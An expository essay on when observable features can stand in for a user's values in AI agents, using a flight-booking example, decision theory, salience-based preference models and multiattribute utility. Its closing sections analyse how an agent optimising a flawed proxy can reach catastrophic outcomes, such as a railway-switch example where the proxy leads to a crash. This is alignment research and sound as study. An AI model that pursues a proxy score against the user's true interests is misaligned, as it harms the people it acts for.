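# When observable features of an agent's behaviour can stand in for a user's full set of values

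## What does it mean for observable features to stand in for a user's values?

An agent acts for someone else, called the user. Lawyers and estate agents do this, and AI systems now do it too when they book travel, buy groceries or write software with little supervision. The user cares about more things than anyone could list, so the agent has to work from features, which are quantities that someone can observe, such as what a ticket costs, how long a flight takes, or whether the user complained afterwards. A surrogate, which much of the literature calls a "proxy", is a score that the agent computes from features and uses in place of the user's values.

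Surrogates go wrong in two ways. The features may lack information needed for the choice, which tuning the score can't fix, or the score may weigh the information badly, which better weights can fix. Decision theorists and statisticians have exact definitions of "enough information". Most of these rest on the idea that once someone knows the features, knowing the rest of the user's values would add nothing relevant to the choice.

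### A travel assistant

Take an assistant that books flights. Each flight it could book is an action, *a*. Booking one leads to an outcome, which covers everything about the trip and its aftermath that the user might care about. True utility, *U*, is a function that ranks outcomes by everything the user values. Nobody can write *U* down in full for a real person. It is a modelling device, useful because it gives a meaning to "the best choice". For the example, suppose the user minds exactly three things:

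U = −price/100 − hours − 2 if the user arrives tired

An extra $100 lowers the user's utility, U, as much as an extra hour in the air, and arriving tired lowers it as much as two extra hours. Flight A costs $200, takes 5 hours and is restful, so U = −7. Flight B costs $100, takes 9 hours and leaves the user tired, so U = −12.

The assistant has no data on tiredness. Its feature map, φ, takes an outcome and returns only the price and the hours. A surrogate is any function of φ, often a weighted sum of the features. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) uses a weighted sum for both the reward a designer writes down and the reward the designer has in mind.

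What *U* ranks depends on what one means by the user's values. These could be stated preferences (what the user says they want), revealed preferences (what the user's choices imply), or considered interests (what is good for the user, or what the user would want after thinking it over with knowledge of the facts). Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, draws finer distinctions and finds problems with each option: King Midas was harmed by getting exactly what he asked for, addicts reveal preferences for things that harm them, and people with few opportunities may learn to want less.

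Much technical work ignores these differences. Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, annotated 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values and use preferences instead. The definitions of sufficiency work for any of the three kinds, but an analyst has to choose one and use it throughout, because features that suffice for predicting which news story someone will click on may be useless for predicting which one they will be glad to have read.

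### Three strengths of sufficiency

The strictest condition, which we call determination, is that any two outcomes with the same features have the same utility. Utility is then a function of the features, so U = u(φ) for some function *u*.

It is a lot to assume that observable features capture everything a real person values. The essay *The Pointers Problem* argues that people's values concern the actual state of the world, including parts they will never observe. For example, someone may hope that a person who went missing ten years ago is living happily, and may never find out. Two worlds can match in every observable respect and still differ in whether the missing person is happy.

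Screening off asks for less:

E[U | φ, a] = E[U | φ] for every available action a

The left side is the utility to expect when one knows both the features and the action that produced them; the right side leaves the action out. If the two are equal, the features screen off the action from expected utility. (Medical statisticians use a causal relative of this condition when an early test result stands in for a later outcome.)

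Decision sufficiency is a weaker condition still. A surrogate is decision-sufficient if the action with the highest expected score also has the highest expected true utility, or comes within a stated margin of it. This is a property of a particular score and a particular set of options, whereas determination and screening off concern the features rather than any score.

Determination implies screening off immediately, because if U = u(φ) then both sides of the equation equal u(φ). Getting from screening off to decision sufficiency takes one more ingredient, which is that the score must be the correct conditional expectation, s(φ) = E[U | φ]. Then for any available action:

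E[s(φ) | a] = E[ E[U | φ] | a ] = E[ E[U | φ, a] | a ] = E[U | a]

The first step substitutes the definition of the score, the second uses screening off, and the third uses the rule that averaging the averages gives the overall average. Every action's expected score therefore equals its expected utility, so the two rankings agree. This guarantee requires the correct score. An assistant that subtracted a full unit for every $10 would wrongly book flight B, and the error would come from the score rather than the features.

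Neither implication holds in reverse. Suppose that one seat in four on every flight is next to a crying baby, and that sitting there on a short flight is enough to make the user tired. Two trips with the same price and hours can then differ by two units of utility, so determination fails. Screening off still holds because the share of these seats is the same on every flight. Once the price and hours are known, knowing which flight the user took doesn't help predict utility, and a score that subtracts half a unit from every short flight is right on average.

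Suppose instead that there are no babies, and that two $400, five-hour flights are on sale alongside flight A. One leaves by day and is restful (U = −9), and the other leaves at night and is tiring (U = −11). Their features are identical but their utilities differ, so learning which one the user took changes the expected utility, and screening off fails. A score based on price and hours still correctly ranks A first, since choosing the best flight takes less information than working out each flight's utility.

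The definition allows a margin because exact equality is rare. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2017) raises the same problem with exact methods for grouping situations, which can't group anything when no two situations are exactly alike. If every action's expected score is within ε of its expected utility, choosing the action with the highest expected score loses at most 2ε of expected utility, because the score can be up to ε too high for the chosen action and up to ε too low for the best one.

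The averaging is a weak point, because people with the same utilities and beliefs can differ in how much risk they will accept. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) describes two diners, Nate and Kate, who both value a fashionable restaurant more than twice as much as a dull one and think they have an even chance of getting a table there. Nate takes the gamble, while Kate chooses the dull restaurant, which is certain to have room. An assistant that knew their utilities and beliefs exactly would still not know what to book for either of them. One can treat Kate's caution as part of her utilities, an approach Clatterbuck and colleagues discuss but do not favour. Otherwise, screening off has to cover the whole spread of possible utilities, not just the mean, and the score has to include more than an average.

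Decision sufficiency is also a weak basis for planning several steps ahead. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, by Walsh, Li and Littman, describes five ways of treating different situations as the same in reinforcement learning, where software learns by trial and reward. The strictest preserves everything about what each action leads to, while the loosest preserves only which action is best. A planner that works with the merged situations finds a policy (a rule for what to do in each situation) that is also optimal in the full problem under every scheme except the loosest, where it can fail to do so. In the paper's small grid world, the loosest scheme kept only one of four variables, the largest reduction of the five, but standard planning methods then produced a worse policy.

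### The night flight

While only trips of more than eight hours tire the user, price and hours are enough. The surrogate

s = −price/100 − hours − 2 if the trip takes more than 8 hours

matches *U* on every flight, and determination holds. Then the airline adds a night flight, C. It costs $100 and takes 5 hours, and the user arrives tired.

| Flight | Price | Hours | User arrives | True utility | Old surrogate |
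|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $200 | 5 | rested | −7 | −7 |
| B | $100 | 9 | tired | −12 | −12 |
| C (new) | $100 | 5 | tired | −8 | −6 |

The assistant books C, although the user would have been one unit better off on A. The airline changed the available options, while the user's values and the score stayed the same. Whether a surrogate is sufficient always depends on the available options, so one with a perfect record can fail on the first option of a new kind.

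With flight C in the table, the old score is wrong, but price and hours are still enough to choose correctly. No two flights happen to have the same price and hours, so a revised score that gave −8 to any five-hour flight at $100 would work. But if the airline added a restful day flight, D (U = −6), that also cost $100 and took five hours, C and D would have the same features and different utilities. No score based only on price and hours could separate them, so the assistant would need another feature, perhaps the departure time.

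Sevetlidis (2026), in *Bayes-Sufficient Representations in Supervised Learning*, defines a representation (in effect, a set of features) as sufficient if at least one rule based on it picks an optimal action, whether or not anyone has found that rule. What counts as sufficient also depends on the task. Suppose the chance of "yes" is 0.55 in one case and 0.95 in another. Features that don't distinguish the two cases are sufficient for guessing yes or no, since the best guess is "yes" in both, but not for reporting the probability. Older definitions are stricter. Fisher's sufficiency preserves all the information a sample contains about an unknown parameter, and Blackwell's compares sources of information across all decision problems.

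The agent likewise needs to learn only what could affect its choice about the user's values. *Data Informativeness in Linear Optimization under Uncertainty* (Bennouna, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a city that wants the cheapest route for a subway line but does not know what each stretch would cost to dig. If both ends lie in the north, surveying the far south would waste money. The paper's theorem covers linear problems, where the cost of an option is a weighted sum and the weights are uncertain. It shows that data are sufficient to find the best option exactly when, together with what the planner already knows, they cover every direction in which a change of weights could change the best choice.

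In the traveller example, the unknown weights are the user's values. Flights A and C differ by $100 and in how tired they leave the user. To choose between them, the assistant only has to know whether arriving tired bothers the user more than spending another $100. How the user feels about flight time doesn't matter, because both flights take five hours.

*Learning Decision-Sufficient Representations for Linear Optimization* (Ye, Amin and Özdağlar, 2026) proves that even counting these directions is NP-hard, so no fast general method for finding them exists unless P equals NP. It also gives a practical alternative, learning the directions from past cases. If a new case comes from the same source as the past ones, the chance that the learned set falls short on it shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of past cases. This guarantee doesn't cover Flight C, which came from a different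 source.

An agent can at least use a surrogate's history to tell where not to trust it. In the main example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, an engineer designs a reward for a robot that will cross grass and dirt, but the robot then encounters lava, which the reward does not penalise. They propose treating the written reward as evidence of what the engineer wanted, given the terrain the engineer had in mind. A reward that penalises lava and one that doesn't would have produced the same behaviour on grass and dirt, so the robot should consider both possible and steer around the lava. Similarly, "long trips cost two extra units" and "tiring trips cost two extra units" fit every flight before C equally well, so an assistant that considered both possible would have had a reason to ask before booking.

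### The user's behaviour as evidence

Price and hours describe the agent's actions and their results. The user's own behaviour, such as picking a flight, cancelling a booking or complaining, is instead evidence about *U*, which the assistant can use to build a better score.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give a general method for inferring what a person values from their behaviour. The method treats whatever the person did as a choice from a set of options, some of them only implicit, and assumes that people are more likely to choose better options. The probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(β × its reward), where β measures how reliably the person chooses well. For example, someone who switches a robot off could have left it running, so the robot should infer that its plan was worse than stopping.

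What a choice reveals depends on the alternatives. Suppose the assistant gives even odds to two hypotheses, that tiredness has no effect on the user's utility and that it lowers it by two units, and let β be 1. If the user is offered A and C, the probability of choosing A is 27% under the first hypothesis and 73% under the second, so after seeing the user choose A, the assistant should be 73% confident that tiredness matters. If the user had chosen A over B instead, the probabilities would have been 95% and 99%, and the assistant's confidence would have risen only from 50% to 51%, even though the user booked the same flight. And if A had sold out before the user looked, a booking on C would show nothing about tiredness, but an assistant that wrongly assumed A was available would think it did.

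People often fail to mention things like their tiredness. *Beyond expert users* (2026) borrows a classification from economics in which people can easily form a view on some features, such as price, can judge others only after seeing examples, and lack the knowledge to judge the rest. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared people's written instructions to an AI agent with records of the same people's choices. As few as two choices predicted as well as the written prompt, and participants often misjudged which method served them better.

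Requests can also rule out things the user would happily accept. In *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe a traveller who asks for restaurants rated at least 3.8 but would take a lower rating at less than half the price. They let AI agents use up to ten questions or sample plans to revise such requests for simulated users. Each user had hidden utilities, from which the researchers could compute every acceptable plan. The best agents' revisions allowed 32% of the acceptable plans, weighted by how strongly the user would feel about each. Adding a single correct trade-off to the request allowed more than 52%. The agents mostly asked about preferences, but showing concrete plans worked better. When 20 people checked the simulation, the majority agreed with its results in 11 of 12 scenarios, and the other was a tie.

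*TREK* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tested 15 AI agents on trip planning, also found that unstated needs were the main difficulty. The strongest agent, GPT-5.6, met travellers' unstated needs on 46.3% of the tasks that involved any, and passed every other kind of check at least 86.7% of the time. However, the test itself uses a surrogate for needs, a fixed table of the facilities required by each of 13 types of traveller, such as "elderly" or "with children". An agent could therefore score perfectly and still book a night flight for a user who would not want one.

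Even unlimited observation of a user's choices would leave gaps in what an agent could learn about the user's values. *The Pointers Problem* points out that choices reveal nothing about how much someone values the happiness of people whom those choices never affect. This gap is harmless if the agent has the same options as the user, because the happiness of people whom none of the options affect cannot change which option is best. An agent with more options than the user can affect those people, and the user's choices cannot show how much weight to give their happiness.

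## When does a person's preference depend on only some features?

On any one occasion, people seem to compare options on a few properties and ignore the rest, though the traveller who cares about exactly three things is a simplification. Dietrich and List (2010), in *Where do preferences come from?*, turn this observation into a formal model and give exact conditions under which a few features determine what someone prefers.

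The idea has a precursor in economics. Lancaster's *A New Approach to Consumer Theory* (1976), first published in 1966, assumes that consumers have preferences over the characteristics of goods rather than the goods themselves. We can then predict what a shopper will think of a yoghurt they have never seen, if its fat, flavour and price are familiar. Dietrich and List add that which characteristics matter can change from one occasion to the next.

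### Salient properties

The model starts with a set of alternatives and a set of properties, each of which an alternative either has or lacks. A person forming a preference focuses on some of these properties, which Dietrich and List call motivationally salient. The set of salient properties, M, is the person's motivational state. For example, someone who has suffered from gallstones may start choosing food by whether it is healthy and stop caring whether it tastes rich.

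The person has one preference order for each state they could be in. Dietrich and List leave out uncertainty and assume that each order ranks every pair of alternatives, though they note that the approach can also handle orders that leave some pairs unranked.

Write M(x) for the salient properties that alternative x has. Preferences are property-based if a single ranking of property combinations, called the weighing relation, generates the person's order in every state:

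x ≽ y in state M if and only if M(x) ≥ M(y)

Here x ≽ y means that the person likes x at least as much as y, and ≥ is the weighing relation, which stays the same when the motivational state changes.

Two axioms connect salience to preference. The first is:

Axiom 1: if M(x) = M(y), then x ~ y in state M

In words, a person is indifferent between two alternatives that have the same salient properties. The second axiom concerns what happens when more properties become salient, so that the state grows from M to a larger set N:

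Axiom 2: if neither x nor y has any of the properties that N adds to M, then x ≽ y in state M if and only if x ≽ y in state N

For example, if someone starts to care whether a hotel has a pool, their preference between two hotels without pools should stay the same.

Axiom 1 is determination, the strictest form of sufficiency, applied to the salient properties. Any larger set of features that includes the salient properties is also sufficient, since two alternatives that match on the larger set must match on the salient properties. But the guarantee only holds within one state, which Dietrich and List illustrate with four cakes. Each cake is either sweet or plain, and either healthy or unhealthy. The weighing relation ranks {sweet, healthy} first, then {healthy}, then {sweet}, then the empty set.

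| Salient properties | The person's ranking | Features needed |
|---|---|---|
| Sweet, healthy | sweet healthy ≻ plain healthy ≻ sweet unhealthy ≻ plain unhealthy | Both |
| Sweet | sweet healthy ~ sweet unhealthy ≻ plain healthy ~ plain unhealthy | Sweetness |
| Healthy | sweet healthy ~ plain healthy ≻ sweet unhealthy ~ plain unhealthy | Healthiness |
| None | all four tied | None |

When sweetness is the only salient feature, both sweet cakes reduce to {sweet}, so they tie. Both plain cakes reduce to the empty set, which ranks below {sweet}.

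Suppose an assistant buys cake for this person and records only whether each cake is healthy. When healthiness is the only salient property, the assistant always chooses correctly. When both properties are salient, it still chooses correctly between a plain healthy cake and a sweet unhealthy one, but it can't distinguish a plain healthy cake from a sweet healthy one, which the person now prefers. When only sweetness is salient, it may buy a plain healthy cake when the person wanted a sweet unhealthy one. An assistant that recorded both properties would have enough features in all four states, but it would still need to know the person's current state to score the cakes correctly.

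### One weighing relation for every state

Dietrich and List prove that a person satisfies both axioms exactly when their preferences are property-based. The theorem's one assumption about psychology is that if M and N are both possible states, then so is the state in which only the properties common to M and N are salient.

The proof uses this assumption to compare rankings made in different states. Suppose that x and y have the same salient properties in state M as two other alternatives, x′ and y′, have in state N. For one weighing relation to cover both states, the person has to rank x against y in M the same way as x′ against y′ in N. Every salient property that x has in M is also one that x′ has in N, so it belongs to both states and x keeps it in the shared state. The same goes for the other three alternatives, so by Axiom 2 neither ranking changes in the shared state. There, x and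 x′ have the same salient properties, so by Axiom 1 the person is indifferent between them, and likewise between y and y′. The two rankings therefore agree, which the axioms would not guarantee if the shared state were impossible.

The weighing relation can be cyclic even when every preference order is transitive. Dietrich and List (2013), in *A reason-based theory of rational choice*, describe a buyer choosing among a Hummer that is fast and big, a Beetle that is fast and green, and a hybrid that is big and green. When speed and size are salient, the buyer prefers the Beetle to the hybrid, so fast outranks big. When size and greenness are salient, the buyer prefers the Hummer to the Beetle, so big outranks green. When speed and greenness are salient, the buyer prefers the hybrid to the Hummer, so green outranks fast.

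No score that gives each combination of properties a fixed number could reproduce this circle. An assistant would need different scores for different states, even though the same three features are enough in all of them. The circle also depends on which cars are for sale. If the dealer stocked cars with just one of the three properties, a buyer who found all three salient would have to rank those cars consistently, and the circle would disappear.

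### Changing one's mind without learning anything

Standard rational choice theory attributes changes in preference to new information. On this view, someone who stops ordering a dish has learned something about it. Dietrich and List (2011), in *A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change*, argue that a change in which features are salient can also change preferences, without any new information. A poor person who becomes rich may stop caring about how the alternatives relate to poverty, while still knowing everything about poverty they knew before.

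Dietrich and List give two good reasons to doubt that hidden information lies behind every such change. Learning rules out possibilities for good, so it can't easily explain someone who keeps switching back and forth. And if people's preferences changed only through learning, they would never need to protect themselves from their own later preferences, but they plainly do. For example, someone fighting an alcohol addiction may stay out of a bar because they expect to want the wine once inside.

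In the earlier example, a user who isn't thinking about how they will feel on arrival ranks the night flight, C (−6), above flight A (−7), as the old surrogate does. When the same user considers tiredness, they rank A (−7) above C (−8). The user may have known all along that night flights are tiring, and an agent can change the ranking by choosing whether to mention the departure time.

The model doesn't determine which ranking the assistant should serve, but Dietrich and List distinguish the properties that actually motivate someone from those that ought to, according to some standard such as self-interest or morality. An assistant that serves the user's revealed preferences at the moment of booking may be right to book C, while one that serves the user's considered interests should book A. The two assistants have different definitions of true utility, and more data about flights wouldn't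 show which definition is right.

### Features that matter but can be left out

Some features matter to the user and are still safe to ignore in a particular choice. Decision analysts, who help organisations choose between options with many attributes, have a condition for this. Keeney (1976), in *Utility Independence Properties on Overlapping Attributes*, calls a group of attributes preferentially independent of the rest if the person's ranking of outcomes that differ only within the group does not depend on the level at which the rest are fixed. In symbols, let a and b be two settings of the group, and let z and z′ be any two settings of everything else:

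if (a, z) ≽ (b, z), then (a, z′) ≽ (b, z′)

The traveller's utilities satisfy this condition, with price and hours as the group and tiredness as the rest:

| Ticket | User arrives rested | User arrives tired |
|---|---|---|
| $100, 5 hours | −6 | −8 |
| $200, 5 hours | −7 | −9 |

The cheaper ticket is better by one unit in both columns. Tiredness still matters, because it makes the outcome two units worse for the user in either row.

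An assistant that ignores tiredness will choose correctly between two tickets in the same column. Flights A and C are in different columns, because A costs $200 and the user arrives rested, while C costs $100 and the user arrives tired. So preferential independence justifies ignoring an attribute only if the agent's choice leaves that attribute unchanged. If the choice does change it, the assistant may still get the right answer, but only because the change is too small to matter or favours the option that scores higher anyway.

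Without preferential independence, even an attribute that the agent can't affect may be essential. Suppose a user likes a window seat by day and an aisle seat at night. An assistant that picks a seat on a flight the user has already booked can't change the time of day, but it has to know it to choose the right seat.

When outcomes are uncertain, a stronger condition is needed, which Keeney calls utility independence. The person's ranking of gambles over the group of features must also not depend on the other features. Suppose a user prefers to arrive earlier, whatever the trip is for. The user might choose an even chance of arriving at 8 a.m. or 1 p.m. over a certain arrival at 11 a.m. when going on holiday, but not when going to a noon job interview. Arrival time is then preferentially independent of the trip's purpose but not utility independent of it, and an assistant that ignored the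 purpose could book the wrong connection.

### Adding up the attributes

Preferential independence also explains when a surrogate can be a simple sum. Smith and Dyer (2021), in *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions*, state the classic result, which goes back to Debreu's *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory* (2013), first published in 1960, and which appears in the textbook that Keeney wrote with Howard Raiffa. With three or more attributes, and some technical conditions, one can write the person's values as

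v(x) = v₁(x₁) + v₂(x₂) + … + vₙ(xₙ)

exactly when every subset of the attributes is preferentially independent of the others. Each term depends on one attribute, so when two options have the same level of an attribute, its term cancels out of the comparison. An agent can then leave out every attribute that its options have in common. If it leaves out one on which they differ, its comparison is off by exactly the difference in that attribute's term, which is two units for flights A and C.

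Smith and Dyer mention a US Air Force study that used a sum like this to score 43 systems concepts on 134 attributes. Nobody could check every subset of 134 attributes for preferential independence, because there are more than 10⁴⁰. But Keeney cites a theorem by W. M. Gorman that makes this unnecessary. If two overlapping groups of attributes are each preferentially independent of the rest, then so are their union, their overlap and the parts outside the overlap. Checking a chain of 133 overlapping pairs would therefore be enough.

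It is easy to get an additive score wrong even with the right attributes. Smith and Dyer imagine someone who values a life by multiplying its quality, on a scale where 1 is perfect health, by the square root of its length in years and by a term for consumption. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, so an additive score exists. For that score, the quality of life "halfway" between 0.2 and 1 has to be the point where the person would give up the same number of years for either half of the improvement. That point is about 0.45. Starting from 50 years in each case, this person would give up 40 years to go from 0.2 to 0.45, and 40 years to go from 0.45 to 1. But if an analyst simply asks which quality is halfway between 0.2 and 1, the natural answer is 0.6, which gives the wrong score.

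An analyst who takes the natural answers at face value will add up quality, the square root of length and the consumption term. That sum can misrank lives because it combines the features wrongly, even though none is missing. If the analyst holds consumption fixed, rescales quality (from 0.2 to 1) and the square root of length (for 0 to 50 years) to run from 0 to 1, and weights them equally, two years in perfect health score 0.60 and eighteen years at quality 0.5 score 0.49. Yet the person values the longer life 1.5 times as much as the shorter one.

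Dietrich and List's 2011 paper replaces yes-or-no properties with dimensions that can take many values. In its simplest form, the second axiom is now that a newly salient dimension can change the preference between two alternatives only if they differ on that dimension. Dietrich and List prove that, given continuous preferences and at least three dimensions that can affect them, utility is the sum of one term for each salient dimension. When a dimension becomes salient or stops being salient, its term is added or removed and the other terms stay the same.

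If this is true, an assistant dealing with ten dimensions would have to learn only ten functions of one variable each, instead of a separate utility function for each of the 1,024 possible states. But the claim could be false. It implies that a user who would pay $100 to save an hour would still pay $100 once they start thinking about tiredness, and some people would surely pay more.

### Can a modeller explain anything by inventing properties?

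A model in which the salient properties can change may seem able to fit any behaviour. In an example from Dietrich and List's 2013 paper, a diner prefers McDonald's to an organic vegan restaurant that serves no alcohol. The preference flips when it becomes salient to the diner whether dinner comes with Bordeaux, even though neither restaurant serves wine. This seems to violate Axiom 2. Dietrich and List respond that a second property must have become salient along with the Bordeaux, namely whether the food is sophisticated, and that one of the restaurants has it. Their explanation is plausible, but it preserves the axiom by adding a property after the fact, and a modeller could do the same for every apparent violation.

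Dietrich and List (2016), in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, concede that the model is empty without limits on which properties count. If "being option x in context K" counts as a property, the model fits every possible pattern of choices, and the explanation of why someone chose x is just that they preferred x there. So they treat the list of admissible properties as a hypothesis. Once a modeller has fixed the list, behaviour can refute the model. If the list for yoghurt covers flavour, fat and sweeteners, a shopper who always chooses one tub over another that matches it on all three is a counterexample. Limits on salience can be tested too. A person who can attend to at most three yes-or-no properties at once can sort alternatives into at most eight levels of preference, one for each combination.

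They also point out that ordinary choice theory has the same problem. Someone who picks the apple from a bowl with an apple, a banana and a coconut, but picks the banana once the coconut is gone, seems inconsistent. A modeller can remove the inconsistency by treating "an apple when there is a coconut" as a different option from "an apple". This method can make any behaviour consistent, so economists also rely on a prior decision about what counts as the same option.

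I think this is a good answer to the charge of emptiness, but it is less help to anyone building a surrogate.

Past choices can show that a list of properties is wrong, but not that it is complete. Several explanations may also fit the same past choices but predict different choices in a new context, as "long trips" and "tiring trips" did once flight C appeared. Dietrich and List suggest favouring simple explanations in which every salient property makes an observable difference. They also suggest drawing on other evidence, such as what people say about their reasons.

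In *Dietrich and List on reasons*, Schwarz likes the model as a flexible version of the decision analysts' approach, but objects that it lacks an informative account of what makes a property salient. Suppose you prefer coffee to peppermint tea because of the taste, and the coffee comes in red cups and the tea in blue ones. A modeller could treat cup colour as the only salient property and still predict your preference correctly, although colour isn't part of your reason. If we define the salient properties as the person's reasons, we can't use the model to explain what reasons are, and it becomes unclear how salience relates to attention.

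The 2013 paper offers three accounts of salience. A property might become salient when the person can conceive of it, when they grasp what it is really like (as a policy maker may fail to do with war), or when they pay attention to it. Dietrich and List deliberately don't choose between them. The choice matters because Axiom 1 is true almost by definition on the first and third accounts, but on the second it is a psychological hypothesis that could be wrong.

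Schwarz also points out that many reasons are not things people value. Rain is a good reason to carry an umbrella, but the person cares about staying dry, and the rain is only evidence that the umbrella will help with that. This is a problem for a theory of reasons, but a surrogate can use such evidence, and even the colour of the cup, as long as it remains connected with what the user values. An assistant that had learned to fetch the red cup would make no mistakes until the café served tea in a red cup.

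## How does a sufficient set of features differ from a complete one?

Sufficient features need not be things the user values, as the red cup example shows. A complete list of what the user values is also not always sufficient, because an agent that has one can still choose badly.

"Complete" has several meanings. A complete inventory names every attribute the user values. The completeness axiom is the assumption that, given any two options, a person prefers one or is indifferent. Someone could name everything they value in a job and still be unable to rank two offers, while someone else could rank every pair of paintings without being able to explain why. In statistics, the word has an unrelated meaning. A statistic is complete if the only function of it that averages to zero under every value of the unknown parameter is the zero function.

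### When an incomplete list is enough

Suppose the user values some attribute, Z, that is missing from the assistant's features, φ. Leaving it out does no harm in three situations.

A feature missing from the list may be a function of the listed ones. If every flight leaves at noon, a flight's duration determines its arrival time, so an assistant that records only price and duration can still serve a user who wants to arrive before dinner.

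Z may be the same under every available action. If every flight leaves from the local airport, for example, a user who hates that airport has to use it whichever flight they take. But if Z changes between occasions, as the time of day did in the seat example, the user's ranking of the other features must also be preferentially independent of Z.

Finally, Z may depend on the action only through the listed features. Suppose the user hates missing connections, and that the chance of missing one depends only on how much time the schedule allows, being 20% with 40 minutes and 2% with 90. In symbols, P(Z | φ, a) = P(Z | φ). If utility is some function u(φ, Z), then

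E[U | φ, a] = Σ u(φ, z) P(z | φ, a) = Σ u(φ, z) P(z | φ) = E[U | φ]

where the sums run over the possible values z of Z. This is screening off. If a missed connection costs the user 10 units of utility, the assistant should subtract 2 units for a 40-minute connection and 0.2 for a 90-minute one. Nobody knows at the time of booking whether the user will miss the connection, so the assistant loses nothing by leaving it off the list.

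A sufficient set of features can become insufficient when the assistant gains new actions. Once the assistant can book flights that leave at other times, the hours of travel no longer determine the arrival time. Once it can use a second airport, the user's dislike of the first one matters. And if it can ask the airline to hold a connecting flight, the risk of missing it no longer depends only on the schedule.

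### A complete list with the wrong trade-offs

Now suppose the list is complete. There are two attributes, *a* and *b*, and the surrogate rises with both, but it gets their relative importance backwards:

U = 2a + b

s = a + 2b

These formulas come from *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026). To quantify the mistake, suppose that neither attribute can be negative and that the agent has a budget of four to divide between them, so a + b is at most 4.

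| Choice (a, b) | True utility | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | 8 | 4 |
| (2, 2) | 6 | 6 |
| (0, 4) | 4 | 8 |

The agent chooses (0, 4), which is worth 4 to the user, although an option worth 8 is available. This can happen even though the score includes every attribute the user values, and even if the data on both attributes are perfect. A surrogate that ignored *b* would have chosen (4, 0), the best option, so including more attributes can lead to a worse choice.

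Cross and colleagues call a score like this a trade-off proxy. It increases with everything the user values but may exchange one attribute for another at the wrong rate. (A subset proxy, by contrast, ignores at least one attribute.)

How much utility the user loses from a wrong rate depends on which combinations are possible. Suppose the budget has diminishing returns, so that a² + b² can be at most 16. The same surrogate now chooses roughly (1.8, 3.6), which is worth about 7.2 to the user, while the best choice is worth about 8.9. The user gets 80% of the best available utility instead of 50%, though the score is the same. If the agent could raise each attribute to 2 without giving up any of the other, every trade-off proxy would choose (2, 2), whatever its weights.

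### The worst case for a trade-off proxy

Cross and colleagues generalise this. They imagine researchers who train a powerful agent, check that its value function resembles the human one in some stated respect, and then let it optimise the world. They ask whether a terrible value function could pass the check.

To answer it, they need a definition of optimising that doesn't depend on how a particular agent works. An optimiser, in their sense, takes a score s, a starting probability distribution over states of the world, and a number k that measures optimising power. It returns a new distribution, subject to four conditions:

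1. When k = 0, the distribution is unchanged.
2. The expected score never falls as k rises.
3. As k grows without limit, the probability of a score above any level short of the highest possible approaches 1.
4. As k grows without limit, the expected score approaches the highest possible score.

For bounded scores, the last two conditions are equivalent. One example is the Boltzmann optimiser, which multiplies each state's starting probability by exp(k × its score) and rescales the results to sum to 1. It has the same form as Jeon and colleagues' model of user choice, with optimising power in place of the user's reliability.

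A surrogate is η-catastrophic if, for every starting distribution and every optimiser, the expected true utility ends up at or below η as k grows without limit. The level η can be anything from the worst possible utility up to, but not including, the best. If η is the worst possible utility, the surrogate is called catastrophic.

The definition excludes a surrogate that does harm under some optimisers and good under others. But it also covers some small losses, for which "catastrophic" is a strong word. If the best available utility is 8, a surrogate that always led to 7.9 would be 7.9-catastrophic.

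The theorem about trade-off proxies uses the Pareto frontier, the set of possible combinations in which no attribute can increase unless another decreases. When the set of possible combinations is bounded, an η-catastrophic trade-off proxy exists if and only if some point on the frontier has true utility of η or less.

In the example with a budget of four, the frontier is the line a + b = 4, where true utility ranges from 4, at (0, 4), to 8, at (4, 0). The trade-off proxy a + 2b therefore reduces the user's utility to 4, and no trade-off proxy can guarantee a lower value.

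A score that increases with every attribute can't have its maximum below the frontier, because some other possible combination would score higher. To prove the converse, Cross and colleagues take any point on the frontier and construct an increasing, continuous score whose only maximum is at that point. The score may have to be a curved function rather than a weighted sum.

One example is an agent that runs a restaurant kitchen on a fixed budget. Its designers have trained it to care about both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, and it has accurate data on both. Better ingredients make customers happier but leave money for fewer meals. At one end of the frontier between the two, the kitchen serves the most meals and customer satisfaction is zero. By the theorem, some score that rewards both attributes is highest at that point.

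Complete catastrophe, in which the user ends up with the worst possible outcome, is harder to produce with a trade-off proxy. It requires a possible combination that is better on at least one attribute, and worse on at least one other, than each of the other possible combinations. In the budget example, (0, 4) can't be the worst outcome because it equals (0, 0) on one attribute and beats it on the other. Cross and colleagues draw a slanted rhombus with two corners that meet the condition, but concede that the shape is not very natural. They regard shapes in which every trade-off proxy is safe, like the one where both attributes can reach 2 together, as equally unnatural.

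### Agreement in almost every case

Cross and colleagues have two theorems about trying to catch a bad surrogate by comparing it with the user's own valuations. Both hold even if the surrogate doesn't increase with every attribute.

The simpler result covers a world with a finite number of states, N. The user and the surrogate each give every state a score between 0 and 1, and the surrogate passes the test if its scores differ from the user's true utility on at most a share β of the states. Suppose the user doesn't value all states equally and gives none of them a perfect score of 1. Then a catastrophic surrogate can pass if and only if β is at least 1/N, that is, if the test allows at least one mistake. The proof constructs such a surrogate by changing the score of the user's worst state to 1 and leaving every other score correct. An agent with enough optimising power will then bring about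 the worst state.

In the paper's example, an agent controls two railway switches. The user assigns a value of 0.9 to letting both trains go straight, 0.7 or 0.4 to turning one of them (depending on which), and 0 to turning both, which makes them crash. A surrogate that scores the first three settings correctly but gives the crash a 1 matches the user's values on 75% of the settings. With 20 switches, and so 1,048,576 settings, a surrogate could match the user's values on more than 99.9999% of them and still be catastrophic.

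The test can be looser if the user regards some states as perfect. A surrogate that gives any of them a score of 1 is not catastrophic, because an optimiser might choose that state. A catastrophic surrogate must therefore be wrong about every perfect state as well as the worst one. If the user assigns at least three different values and M of the states are perfect, a catastrophic surrogate must have a β of at least (M + 1)/N, so a user who regards more states as perfect is safer.

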